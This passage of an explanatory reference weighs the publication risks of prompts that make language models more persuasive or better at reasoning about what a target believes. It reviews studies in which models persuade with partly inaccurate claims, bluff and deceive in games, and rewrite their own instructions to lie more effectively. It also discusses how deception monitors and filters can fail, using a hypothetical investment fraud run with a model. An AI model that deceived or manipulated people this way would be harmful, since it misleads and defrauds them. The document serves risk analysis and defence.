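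By the usual definitions, a prompt that asks for evidence produces persuasion rather than manipulation, and a false claim made by mistake isn't deception. But these distinctions may not matter much to someone who hears 25 claims in about ten minutes, more than a third of them wrong, and has little chance to check any. A reviewer who read only the prompt would probably consider it harmless, because it asks the model to be informative. Reviewers have to measure the model's accuracy to see that the prompt lowers it.

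### How the prompt compares with bigger models and extra training

The same experiments show how much a prompt matters next to other ways of making a model persuasive.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Facts prompt instead of the plain prompt | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| Reward model, added to two open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, added to commercial models | 0.63 |
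| Tailoring the conversation to the individual | 0.43 |

On these figures, the facts prompt had about the same effect as a 28-fold increase in the computing used to train the model. That comparison is rough, because size had a clear benefit only among open models that the researchers had given the same conversational training. Among the commercial models, the benefit of size was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. How a developer finished training its model seemed to matter more than the prompt or the model's size. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

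A reward model is a second model that scores the first one's output. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Among the open models, the reward model also lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 points.

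Like a scaffold, a reward model leaves the persuading model's weights unchanged, but it is much harder to reproduce because someone has to collect tens of thousands of conversations and record how each one changed a person's mind. The facts prompt produced a similar average gain with a short instruction. The two tests used different models, so the similarity is only approximate, but it shows that an easily reproduced technique can matter as much as one that takes far more work.

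The effects of these techniques can also add up. When the researchers selected the conversations expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, training and tailoring, the average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. In the selected conversations, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate.

### What prompting contributed when AI beat the experts

A later experiment drew more attention because its human persuaders included world-champion debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of human persuader. The models moved political opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 4.6 more than elite debaters and 5.9 more than professional canvassers.

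Every model in these contests received the facts prompt from the 2025 experiments. No group received a plain prompt, so the results don't show how much of the lead came from prompting. If the facts prompt still added 2.3 points, the models would have beaten the debaters by about 2 points without it. Its effect may well have changed, though, since newer models might supply plenty of facts unprompted.

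The study offers some evidence about what a persuader gains from knowing the technique. Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They saw how the researchers had prompted the AI, practised against it, and looked up what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), and they still trailed the AI by about 4 points.

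A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues delayed the AI's replies and prompted it to keep them to about 50 words, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the facts prompt works by exploiting the model's existing ability to produce many claims quickly. It would also explain why the same advice helped people less, since they can't write out evidence that fast.

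The best prompt also depends on the aim. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Earlier research had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so the researchers chose a different prompt, which told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. People who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more than people who had talked about something neutral, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The experiment again had no comparison prompt, so although it is evidence of what a prompted model can do, it doesn't measure how much the prompt added.

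Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later. The AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. A gain of 2 or 3 points from a better prompt, measured minutes after a conversation, may therefore have little lasting effect. This fading matters less for fraud, where the victim may need to stay persuaded only until they send the money.

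### Reasoning about the target's mind

The prompts in these studies told the model what kind of argument to make. None was a second-order scaffold, which would tell the model to work out what the other person believes about it and use that belief. An author with a strategic-reasoning prompt therefore can't assume that it would make a model more persuasive by as much as the facts prompt did, or by as little as the manipulative one did.

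Of the eight political prompts, the closest to strategic reasoning were deep canvassing, which required the model to learn the person's views, and moral reframing, which required a sense of their values. Both did worse than the plain prompt. Giving models information about the individual also added less than half a point. In short political conversations, at least, attention to the person seems to have helped less than facts did. But deep canvassing may have failed because it used several turns for listening, which left less room for argument. A scaffold that reasoned privately between messages wouldn't use up those turns.

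A brief search found no experiment that gave a model a theory-of-mind scaffold and measured whether it then persuaded people better. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* sounds similar from its title, but its researchers told the people they recruited that the purpose was to compare how well humans and models track mental states.

The nearest evidence comes from a game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which a persuader tries to make a target choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, while the target knows only part. The target will choose the persuader's favourite if it learns two particular facts, but another proposal if it learns everything. To win, the persuader has to work out what the target knows and wants, then reveal some facts and hold back others,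 so the game is a fair model of misleading someone without lying.

The researchers first used a simple program as the target. It answered questions truthfully and responded only to relevant facts, so charm and rhetoric had no effect.

| Persuader | Success when told what the program knew and wanted | Success when it had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

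When o3 had to find out for itself, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with human targets, who played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well. Without being told what the target knew and wanted, o3 succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 34% for human persuaders. Giving o3 this information made no significant difference. In another experiment, on people's own beliefs, o3 again did better than human persuaders, though the difference was significant only when the persuaders had information about the target.

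So o3 could persuade people without the kind of planning that the program required. It may have relied on rhetoric, or people may have volunteered information that the program did not. Either way, a scaffold for reasoning about minds might add little, because the model was already succeeding by other means. But against the program, o3's success rate rose about tenfold once it had information about what the target knew and wanted, so a scaffold that reliably made it gather that information might help it persuade someone careful and hard to charm. GPT-5.4 showed a similar weakness in hide-and-seek, where it used a correct belief about its opponent well but struggled to form one.

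The evidence so far weakly suggests that such a scaffold would add little against ordinary human targets. After exclusions, only 35 games remained in which o3 had the information about a human target, and nobody tried to improve its reasoning with a prompt.

### The missing experiment

An author could fill this gap at moderate cost by having the same model talk to people randomly assigned to the scaffold, a plain instruction to persuade, or the facts prompt. Anyone can already use the facts prompt, so a scaffold that beats the plain instruction but not the facts prompt gives a manipulator no better result than he could get by asking for evidence. The author should also keep replies similar in length, since a scaffold that merely makes the model write more could be mistaken for an advance in reasoning about minds.

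Judging by the precision of the prompt comparison in the political experiments, a researcher needs about 900 conversations per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.3 points, and about four times as many to detect a gain half that size. Participants in the 2026 debating study earned about £12 an hour. At that rate, three groups of 900 people would cost about £11,000 if each session lasted 20 minutes, roughly ten times the cost of the poker comparison. Many university authors could not afford several large groups.

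The task should be one where second-order reasoning is useful. A negotiation like the one over Tom's van would work, because each side has a reason to wonder what the other believes, and a bluff can change the price. In a political chat, what the person thinks of the model's motives may hardly matter. Researchers could run such a negotiation with small bonuses, tell participants afterwards about any deception, and record both how often the model misled them and what it gained. They should repeat it in any other country where they want to apply the result, because Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

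## Estimating the marginal risk of publication

Suppose an author runs that experiment and finds that a second-order scaffold makes a model better at getting money out of people. The harm from publishing the scaffold would still depend on who used it, what they would have done without it, and how soon they would have had something similar.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method for estimating marginal risk from threat modelling in computer security. They wrote it for large general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download, but its six steps suit a prompt just as well. When they applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that those studies could not show by themselves that open models had added to the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

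### Six steps through one fraud

Suppose a second-order scaffold has been published, and a man is running a fake investment scheme by private message. He uses a language model to write to his targets over several weeks to get them to send money.

The assessment begins by naming who would misuse the technique, with what resources, and how. Here the scaffold would make the model consider, before each message, what the target believes about her supposed adviser and whether she has begun to doubt him. An assessor who treats all fraudsters alike will miss that one working alone with no technical skill may depend on a published version, while a gang with a programmer doesn't.

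The existing risk is the harm that would happen without the release. Confidence tricksters have always watched for signs of suspicion, so the man can already do for himself what the scaffold makes a model do. A model lets him hold many conversations at once, with or without the scaffold. He also has the facts prompt and other published methods of persuasion. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly says that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already easy to get elsewhere, though most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such alternatives.

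The assessor then lists the existing defences. Banks can delay or question an unusual payment, social networks can remove fake profiles, and relatives may notice that something is wrong. These defences work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the messages. The company that runs the model can also refuse the request or close the account, but the man can avoid that by running an open-weight model on his own computer.

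The assessor only then looks for evidence of added risk, by comparing what the man achieves with the scaffold and what he would achieve with the tools he already has. The closest experiment is Akbulut and colleagues' finance test, in which manipulative instructions strengthened beliefs but had no significant effect on how people used their money. That test used a different prompt and a made-up fund, so it suggests that the added risk could be zero but doesn't establish that it is.

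The fifth step is to ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. In their two worked examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned models let non-experts make such images and many of the underlying models run on a phone or laptop. One-to-one fraud falls somewhere between these examples. Nobody can withdraw a published prompt, and a filter that looked for its wording would miss a paraphrase. But the money still has to leave the victim's account, and a bank can hold the payment without knowing which prompt the fraudster used.

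Finally, the assessor states her uncertainties and assumptions. Here she assumes that a scaffold tested in games or short chats would work over weeks of messages, that the man would hear about it, and that current models don't already reason this way unprompted. Kapoor and colleagues add that the six steps cannot settle a release decision by themselves, because they include no way to weigh the risk against the benefits and cannot cover misuse that nobody has foreseen.

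### A rough formula

The six steps organise the evidence but don't produce a number. A simple formula, devised for this reference, gives one for a single kind of misuse:

added harm = attempts per month × share of attempts that gain the technique only through publication × rise in success rate × loss per success × reinvention time in months

With invented inputs, the result is

1,000 × 5% × 2 percentage points × $2,000 × 2 months = $4,000.

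Of 1,000 fraud attempts each month, 50 use the technique only because someone published it. The technique raises the success rate of those 50 by 2 percentage points, which adds one victim a month, who loses $2,000. After two months the fraudsters would have had the technique anyway, so publication causes no further harm.

Doubling any input doubles the answer, so the inputs that matter most are those with the widest range of plausible values. The ranges below are also invented. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their original values.

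| Input | Original value | Low and high values | Added harm at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month | 1,000 | 100 and 100,000 | $400 and $400,000 |
| Share that depends on publication | 5% | 1% and 20% | $800 and $16,000 |
| Rise in success rate | 2 points | 0 and 5 points | $0 and $10,000 |
| Loss per success | $2,000 | $500 and $10,000 | $1,000 and $20,000 |
| Reinvention time | 2 months | 0.25 and 12 months | $500 and $24,000 |

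With all five inputs at their high values, the added harm would be $120 million, so an author can't treat $4,000 as a forecast. The formula is more useful for working out which assumptions would produce a worrying total. Changing a single input would push the harm past $1 million only if there were more than 250,000 attempts a month, the average loss exceeded $500,000, or reinvention took more than 40 years. The other two inputs can't do it alone, because neither can exceed 100%.

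The number of attempts has the widest range in the table, and a prompt's author can do little to narrow it. She can measure the rise in success, the only input that could plausibly be zero or even negative, since a scaffold made one older model much worse at hide-and-seek. She can also look for evidence on reinvention time, which has the second-widest range among the inputs that stay above zero. Reinvention time may be much longer for model weights than for prompts.

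The share and the reinvention time are harder to separate than the formula implies, because fraudsters would not all obtain the technique on the same day two months later. If the share that depended on publication fell steadily from 5% to zero over those two months, it would average 2.5%, and the harm would be $2,000.

### How soon others would find the technique

Several people often think of the same prompting method at about the same time. In May 2023, Jieyi Long posted *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, which describes how to make a model explore several lines of reasoning and abandon the ones that fail. Two days later, Yao and colleagues posted *Tree of Thoughts*, which has the same central idea and almost the same name. Neither paper can have been a response to the other, so the general method would still have become public that week if only one of them had been posted.

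Scaffolds for reasoning about other players also appeared close together. Guo and colleagues posted theirs at the end of September 2023, and the Avalon scaffold followed within about a week. K-Level Reasoning came early in 2024. By August 2024, *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent based on Theory of Mind in Guandan* (2024) had given agents explicit beliefs about the other players in Guandan, a Chinese card game for two teams.

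This record probably makes reinvention look faster than it is. Later researchers could read the earlier papers, so only papers published within days of each other are good evidence of independent discovery. Coincidences are also easy to notice, while a method that only one group thought of has no second paper to count. A rediscovery by researchers also doesn't help a fraudster until they publish the method or someone passes it on to him.

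Someone who wants to misuse a published prompt may not need it if current models find the technique by themselves. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet play 100 hands of poker per session, without prompting them to reason about one another's minds. In half of the 20 sessions, the players could keep notes between hands. Those players first labelled their opponents, then predicted their behaviour, and in many cases reasoned about how their opponents saw them, for instance that an opponent thought they were cautious and would therefore believe a bluff. When players had both notes and advice on poker strategy, 18% of hands included a bluff based on a prediction that a particular opponent would fold. The figure was 12% with notes but no advice, and zero without notes.

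That zero may be misleading. Lin and Hou used a language model to judge the players' reasoning from their notes, but they had told the other players not to write files, so those players may have reasoned about their opponents without leaving a record. The players' descriptions of their opponents in the notes pointed in the right direction only 55% of the time, which could easily be chance. Still, second-order reasoning appeared in the notes even though nobody had supplied a theory-of-mind scaffold.

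Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let models rewrite their own instructions. In their simulation, two models compete for a contract, and a client played by GPT-4o chooses between them knowing only what they say about themselves. After one session, the model reviewed what had happened and revised its instructions. With permission to deceive, Qwen3-Max-Preview increased its win rate from 12% to 56% and made more false claims than before. All six models in the study had told at least one falsehood in 84% or more of their single-round bids before any revision, so lying was not new to it. It may have learned to lie more convincingly, or simply to write a better bid. A person might also be harder to fool than GPT-4o. But the result is close to what the investment fraudster would want, and it required only a record of one failure and an instruction to learn from it, with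 no published scaffold.

Not every model is good at refining prompts. In *Agents of Change*, Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025) had three models refine a prompt for the board game Settlers of Catan over ten rounds, then compared the best result with a plain prompt and a human-written one. The table gives the average score in ten games against a strong program. The first player to reach 10 points wins.

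| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt written by people | Prompt written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Large | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Claude nearly doubled its score, while Mistral gained almost nothing. The models could search the web as they worked, so some of the improvement may have come from advice people had published. The game also has little to do with deception. The result is relevant because the project needed few resources. It took 60 hours on two laptops, with the models running on their providers' servers.

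Designing a complete agent was harder. When the same models had to code a Catan player from scratch, their best attempts averaged about 2.7 points, compared with 2.3 for random moves. Researchers have kept working on this problem. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) describes two systems. One, from 2025, keeps a pool of model-written strategies for multiplayer games and improves them through play. In the other, from 2026, a model generates both the strategies and the situations that test them.

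Two months is probably too long for the general idea of a second-order scaffold, because similar scaffolds have been public since 2023 and a current model may produce its own. It could be far too short for a version that depends on something scarce, such as records of which messages worked on real victims. An author should estimate the time separately for each part she might release.

### Why one author's restraint achieves little

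Suppose ten research groups find the same technique independently, and each has a 20% chance of publishing it. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one does is 89%. If one group decides never to publish, that chance falls only to 87%. To get it down to 50%, each group would have to cut its chance of publishing to less than 7%.

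This assumes that the groups decide independently. Groups that follow the same guidelines may well decide alike, which would make it more likely that they all stay silent. Restraint also matters more when fewer groups have the technique. With only two, one group's silence lowers the probability of publication from 36% to 20%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same arithmetic to mistakes. They imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some action alone. Each person's estimate of the action's value is slightly wrong. If *p* is the probability that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of *N* people does so is

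1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In Bostrom and colleagues' example of the unilateralist's curse, the action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of people's errors in estimating it. Each person therefore has a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile, and with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. The action goes ahead too often because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or careless. Real authors also want publications, which would make the problem worse. The curse does no harm when publication is beneficial, because it helps that only one group has to recognise the benefit.

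Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to remove the group's bias. They can do this by sharing their information, by deferring to a vote or an institution, or by demanding a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, where the true value varies as much as people's errors do, a person should act only if her estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when two people could act, or 1 standard deviation above zero when four could.

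Researchers and journals have acted together on risky research before. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Decades later, after two studies that some people thought could help to make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for results that were especially easy to misuse.

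Bostrom and colleagues concede that history seems to favour people who ignored such advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved of leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may once have offset scholars' excessive deference to authority, whereas science now rewards people for being original and first.

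For an author with a strategic-reasoning prompt, the two calculations seem to support opposite decisions. Withholding it will barely change the chance that the technique appears, yet if every author relies on her own judgement, too many harmful techniques will appear. A shared rule would address both problems, because a conference policy can change the decisions of all ten groups at once. But it wouldn't cover people who post prompts on forums or blogs, and a badly designed rule could block too many harmless papers. If any one of three reviewers can veto a paper, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one, 49% of harmless papers will be rejected. Requiring a majority to reject a paper would reduce that to about 10%.

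### Objections to counting only the added harm

Each release raises the baseline for the next one, so authors may never count the accumulated harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up. Suppose ten scaffolds appear in succession, each raising the success rate of fraud by 2 points. Each author estimates an added harm of $4,000, for a total of $40,000. But once all the fraudsters have all ten scaffolds, their success rate has risen by 20 points and victims lose an extra $400,000 every month.

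An author can reply, perhaps correctly, that nearly all of that loss would have happened without her paper, but the other nine can say the same. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) discusses this problem as it applies to AI companies that reserve the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. It compares the problem to the case of a worker who got cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at their mine, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

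The marginal estimate is a reasonable guide to what one author's decision will change, but a poor way to judge whether a field's habits are acceptable. Anyone setting policy for the field also needs a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that AI developers don't consistently say which they use. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends deciding first how much total risk is tolerable. It adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

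A small uplift can also do great harm if enough people use it. With a million attempts a month and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives $4 million, and models make additional attempts very cheap. A defender of publication would answer that the estimate should include only attempts that depend on publication, and that banks and platforms would notice a million attempts much more easily than a thousand.

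However, it is easy to underestimate how many attempts depend on publication. Williams and colleagues point out that a dangerous alternative makes a new release harmless only if bad actors know about the alternative, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. For prompts, the first condition is doubtful, because a scaffold in the appendix of a 2023 paper is available to everyone but perhaps known to few fraudsters. The third may fail too, since a scaffold might work better combined with the facts prompt.

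Readers also learn from a paper that a method works, which may be more useful to them than the method itself. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, so pointing out an especially effective one can increase the risk even if it is already public. He distinguishes this from the danger in specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, or in a general idea. An author who withholds a prompt's wording but reports that it doubled the takings has addressed only the danger in specific data.

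The formula omits this effect because it covers only improvements to frauds that would have happened anyway. Suppose the announcement inspires 100 new attempts a month and 5% of them succeed. Over two months they would cost victims $20,000, five times the original estimate, because each new loss counts in full.

Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. An author who declares her prompt too dangerous to release may interest more fraudsters than one who puts it in an appendix without comment. Careful measurement might even discourage them, since a reported gain of 1 or 2 points, with an interval that includes zero, gives them little reason to try the prompt.

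The last objection to openness is that if a prompt is so trivial that publishing it does little harm, withholding it should do little harm too, since anyone who needs it can write their own. Triviality alone doesn't favour either choice, but withholding the exact wording affects researchers and fraudsters differently. A fraudster can use any version that works, but a researcher checking the result needs the original. If she writes her own version and it fails, she won't know whether the published claim was wrong or her prompt was worse. On the other hand, having to spend an afternoon writing a prompt may put off a casual fraudster, while a researcher can email the author for the original.

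## Estimating what publication gives to defenders and evaluators

The formula for added harm leaves out any benefit a published scaffold has for people who try to stop fraud, such as banks, model providers and safety testers. If what they learn from the paper prevents more harm than fraudsters cause by using the scaffold, publication makes people safer overall.

### When a paper helps attackers more than defenders

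Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave aside the wider benefits of open science, so a paper that helps attackers more may still be worth publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other criminals. For a second-order scaffold this is fairly likely, since similar ones have been public since 2023 and some current models reason this way unprompted. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept the excuse that another research group will soon publish the same thing, because every author could make it. They want an author to ask what decision she would like the whole field to make.

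An attacker must also be able to use what he reads. Some research is useless without expensive equipment or years of training, but a scaffold needs only a model to run it on. The people who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what the author releases. A fraudster who can't program gains a lot from ready-to-run code and little from a description, while one who can program gains mainly from the idea because he can write the code himself.

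The same questions apply to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that defenders are sometimes large technology companies with many AI researchers, who may well find the insight themselves. Companies that sell access to models surely know that a prompt can make a model reason about beliefs, so an author who only raises the alarm tells them nothing new. They might learn something from a careful measurement showing that such a prompt gets more money out of people.

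Publication helps defenders only if they act on what they learn, so the benefit depends on how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it spreads. A model provider can change its service for every customer at once, while a public warning has to reach and convince each potential victim.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument is theoretical, includes no measurements, and predates the wide use of chat models.

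### Why a scaffold is unlike a software bug

People who favour full disclosure in AI often use arguments from computer security, where disclosure has a good record. Software developers can often patch a flaw within weeks of hearing about it. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically.

Nobody can patch a person's tendency to trust an adviser who seems to understand her, and people could hardly do business without it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of thieves who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Recognising colleagues by their voices is normally sensible, and a company can't easily stop doing it just because criminals have learned to exploit it.

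In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

One common suggestion is to warn the public, but Shevlane and Dafoe worry that warnings would also make people distrust true information. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among AI agents. In its game, four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one that takes away a point, and only one agent knows which room is bad. That agent deceived the others in 73% of games, under a broad definition that includes keeping quiet. When it gave an honest warning, the others often challenged it, and those who challenged it entered the bad room twice as often as those who didn't. This is a correlation, and some of the challenged warnings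 may have been less convincing.

Yet a general warning sharply reduced deception in the same game for six of the eight models tested. The researchers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was bad. The informed agent heard the warning too, so it may have become more honest because it expected suspicion. Fraud targets usually don't get such a warning when they need it.

The comparison with software fits the model better than the victim, because a provider can retrain or monitor a model. Casey and colleagues tested two ways to reduce deception in the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The first, called steering, shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty as it ran, and cut deception to 0% of games. The second, further training towards honest answers, cut it to 6%.

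The steering direction came from earlier research on honesty, not from this game, so a defence of this kind may not need to be built around an attacker's exact prompt. If so, publishing a manipulative scaffold would help those who build such defences less than those who test them. Casey and colleagues never told their model to deceive, and a defence that works without such an instruction might fail against a prompt that strongly encourages deception. A fraudster who runs an open model himself can leave out even a defence that works.

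Monitoring is also difficult. A provider can see the instructions its customers send, but a filter for second-order instructions would raise many false alarms, because a negotiator or a teacher may have good reason to ask what the other person believes. Looking for signs of deception in the model's messages may not work either. In the Among Us games, Milkowski and Weninger found that deceptive agents kept using ordinary, task-oriented language rather than switching to denials and justifications. Attackers can also adapt by discarding the text that a detector catches. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the makers of GROVER did this with fake articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many new examples.

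### Whether the same reasoning catches liars

People who can work out what a liar wants them to believe are more likely to detect the lie. If strategic-reasoning scaffolds improved detection as much as they improved bluffing, defenders could use them directly.

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this principle. They used 250 games of Avalon, each with three good and two evil players, and had language models write the dialogue for nearly all of them. They labelled the players' remarks with 37 tactics, from sharing evidence to gaslighting. For each round, they also generated an investigator's reasoning, with hypotheses about each player and a level of suspicion. For the players it suspected most, the investigator also considered what each one wanted it to believe, and why.

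The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. The detector succeeded in a game if it named both evil players and nobody else.

| Detector | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Best trained version of Qwen3-8B | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B before training, same prompt | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |

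Chance could explain a gap of six in so few games, and the top version was the best of several that the researchers trained. The better evidence is that a version they trained three times solved 64% of games on average, compared with 24% for the untrained model with the same prompt.

The detectors did worse against human liars. In 20 games played by people, every trained version judged the players more accurately from round to round than its untrained model. But the version that had solved 18 of 25 artificial games (72%) named exactly the right players in 7 of the 20 human games (35%), compared with 4 (20%) before training. The version that had solved 64% of the artificial games did this in 40% of the human games, no better than before training. Saad and colleagues haven't tested any of the detectors outside Avalon.

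The project does show how a published scaffold can help defenders. Saad and colleagues generated the investigator's reasoning with two prompting methods, one of which was ReCon, Wang and colleagues' 2023 scaffold for Avalon. A model judge preferred ReCon's reasoning in 64% of comparisons. However, Saad and colleagues describe their own implementation of ReCon, so the published idea may have mattered more to them than the original wording.

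They released their data too, arguing that it contains reasoning from the investigator's side and so doesn't teach anyone to deceive. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a liar could also use a record of which remarks aroused suspicion to learn what to avoid. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability, meaning how easily defensive knowledge can be used to improve an attack. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to imitate the labelled deceptive remarks.

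Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, moved more of the reasoning out of the language model. In their Avalon agent, GRAIL, a separate program uses the votes and mission results to calculate how likely each player is to be evil. The language model reads the conversation and outputs only whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same.

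In games with human opponents, three AI agents and one person played the good side, and two people played the evil side. Teams with GRAIL won 67% of 15 games, and teams with OpenAI's o4-mini won 27% of another 15. The difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.054). GRAIL also voted more accurately than the human players.

This is encouraging for defenders but gives little reason to publish second-order scaffolds, because GRAIL uses only first-order reasoning. Much of its success came from tracking the moves in the game. Without the language model's judgements of the conversation, GRAIL still won 75% of its games against AI opponents, even with the smallest model. A fraudster's messages leave no record of votes and missions, though a bank's payment records might serve a similar purpose.

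The same paper reports results for ReCon on both sides of the game, allowing a rare comparison of lying and catching lies. Each pairing of teams played 20 games. The totals below exclude games against opponents that moved at random.

| Agent | Won as the evil side | Won as the good side |
|---|---|---|
| ReCon, running on GPT-4.1 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 of 80 (46%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
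| o4-mini | 29 of 80 (36%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| GRAIL | did not play | 41 of 60 (68%) |

ReCon was the most successful deceiver and one of the weakest detectors, although Wang and colleagues designed it mainly to help good players see through lies. No team used plain GPT-4.1 without ReCon or GRAIL, so neither result can be attributed entirely to the scaffold. Still, an author who writes a scaffold for defenders can't assume it will help them most.

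Other studies also find models better at lying than at catching lies. In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) had ten copies of one model play a game in which three traitors hide among seven faithful players. With GPT-4o, 93% of traitors survived and only 10% of the faithful players' votes went to a traitor. With DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, about a third of traitors survived and more than half of the faithful players' votes went to a traitor. Curvo suggests that models' skill at deception may grow faster than their skill at detecting it.

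Ten games for each of three models are too few to establish a trend. GPT-4o played both roles, so its traitors might also have survived because the faithful players were incompetent. But random voting would have picked a traitor about a third of the time, so a score of 10% suggests that the traitors were misleading the others.

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) complicates Curvo's suggestion. It scores the two skills separately in a small version of the party game Mafia. The best detector was Grok 3 Mini, a cheap, lightweight model that clearly beat Claude Opus 4.1, so skill at detection doesn't simply follow from a model's general strength.

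It is also unclear whether people or models are harder to catch. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026), GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia games and identified the mafia less accurately when the players were GPT-4o than when they were people. Rahimirad and colleagues found the reverse, as GRAIL was less certain about human liars than about AI ones. Kao's detector had only the transcripts, while GRAIL relied heavily on moves, so perhaps models write more convincing lies but play more predictably. Neither study tested that explanation.

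These results concern how well different models or agents detect lies, and hardly any of them measure what a prompt adds. *TactfulToM* (2025), which tests whether models understand white lies, comes closest. It found that asking GPT models to reason step by step barely improved their answers about whether a lie could be detected, and sometimes made them worse. But that is a generic instruction, not a second-order scaffold. An author could fill this gap by having the same model play both the liar and the investigator, with and without her scaffold. If the scaffold improves only the liar's performance, she has little reason to call the paper a contribution to defence.

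### What an evaluator misses without the scaffold

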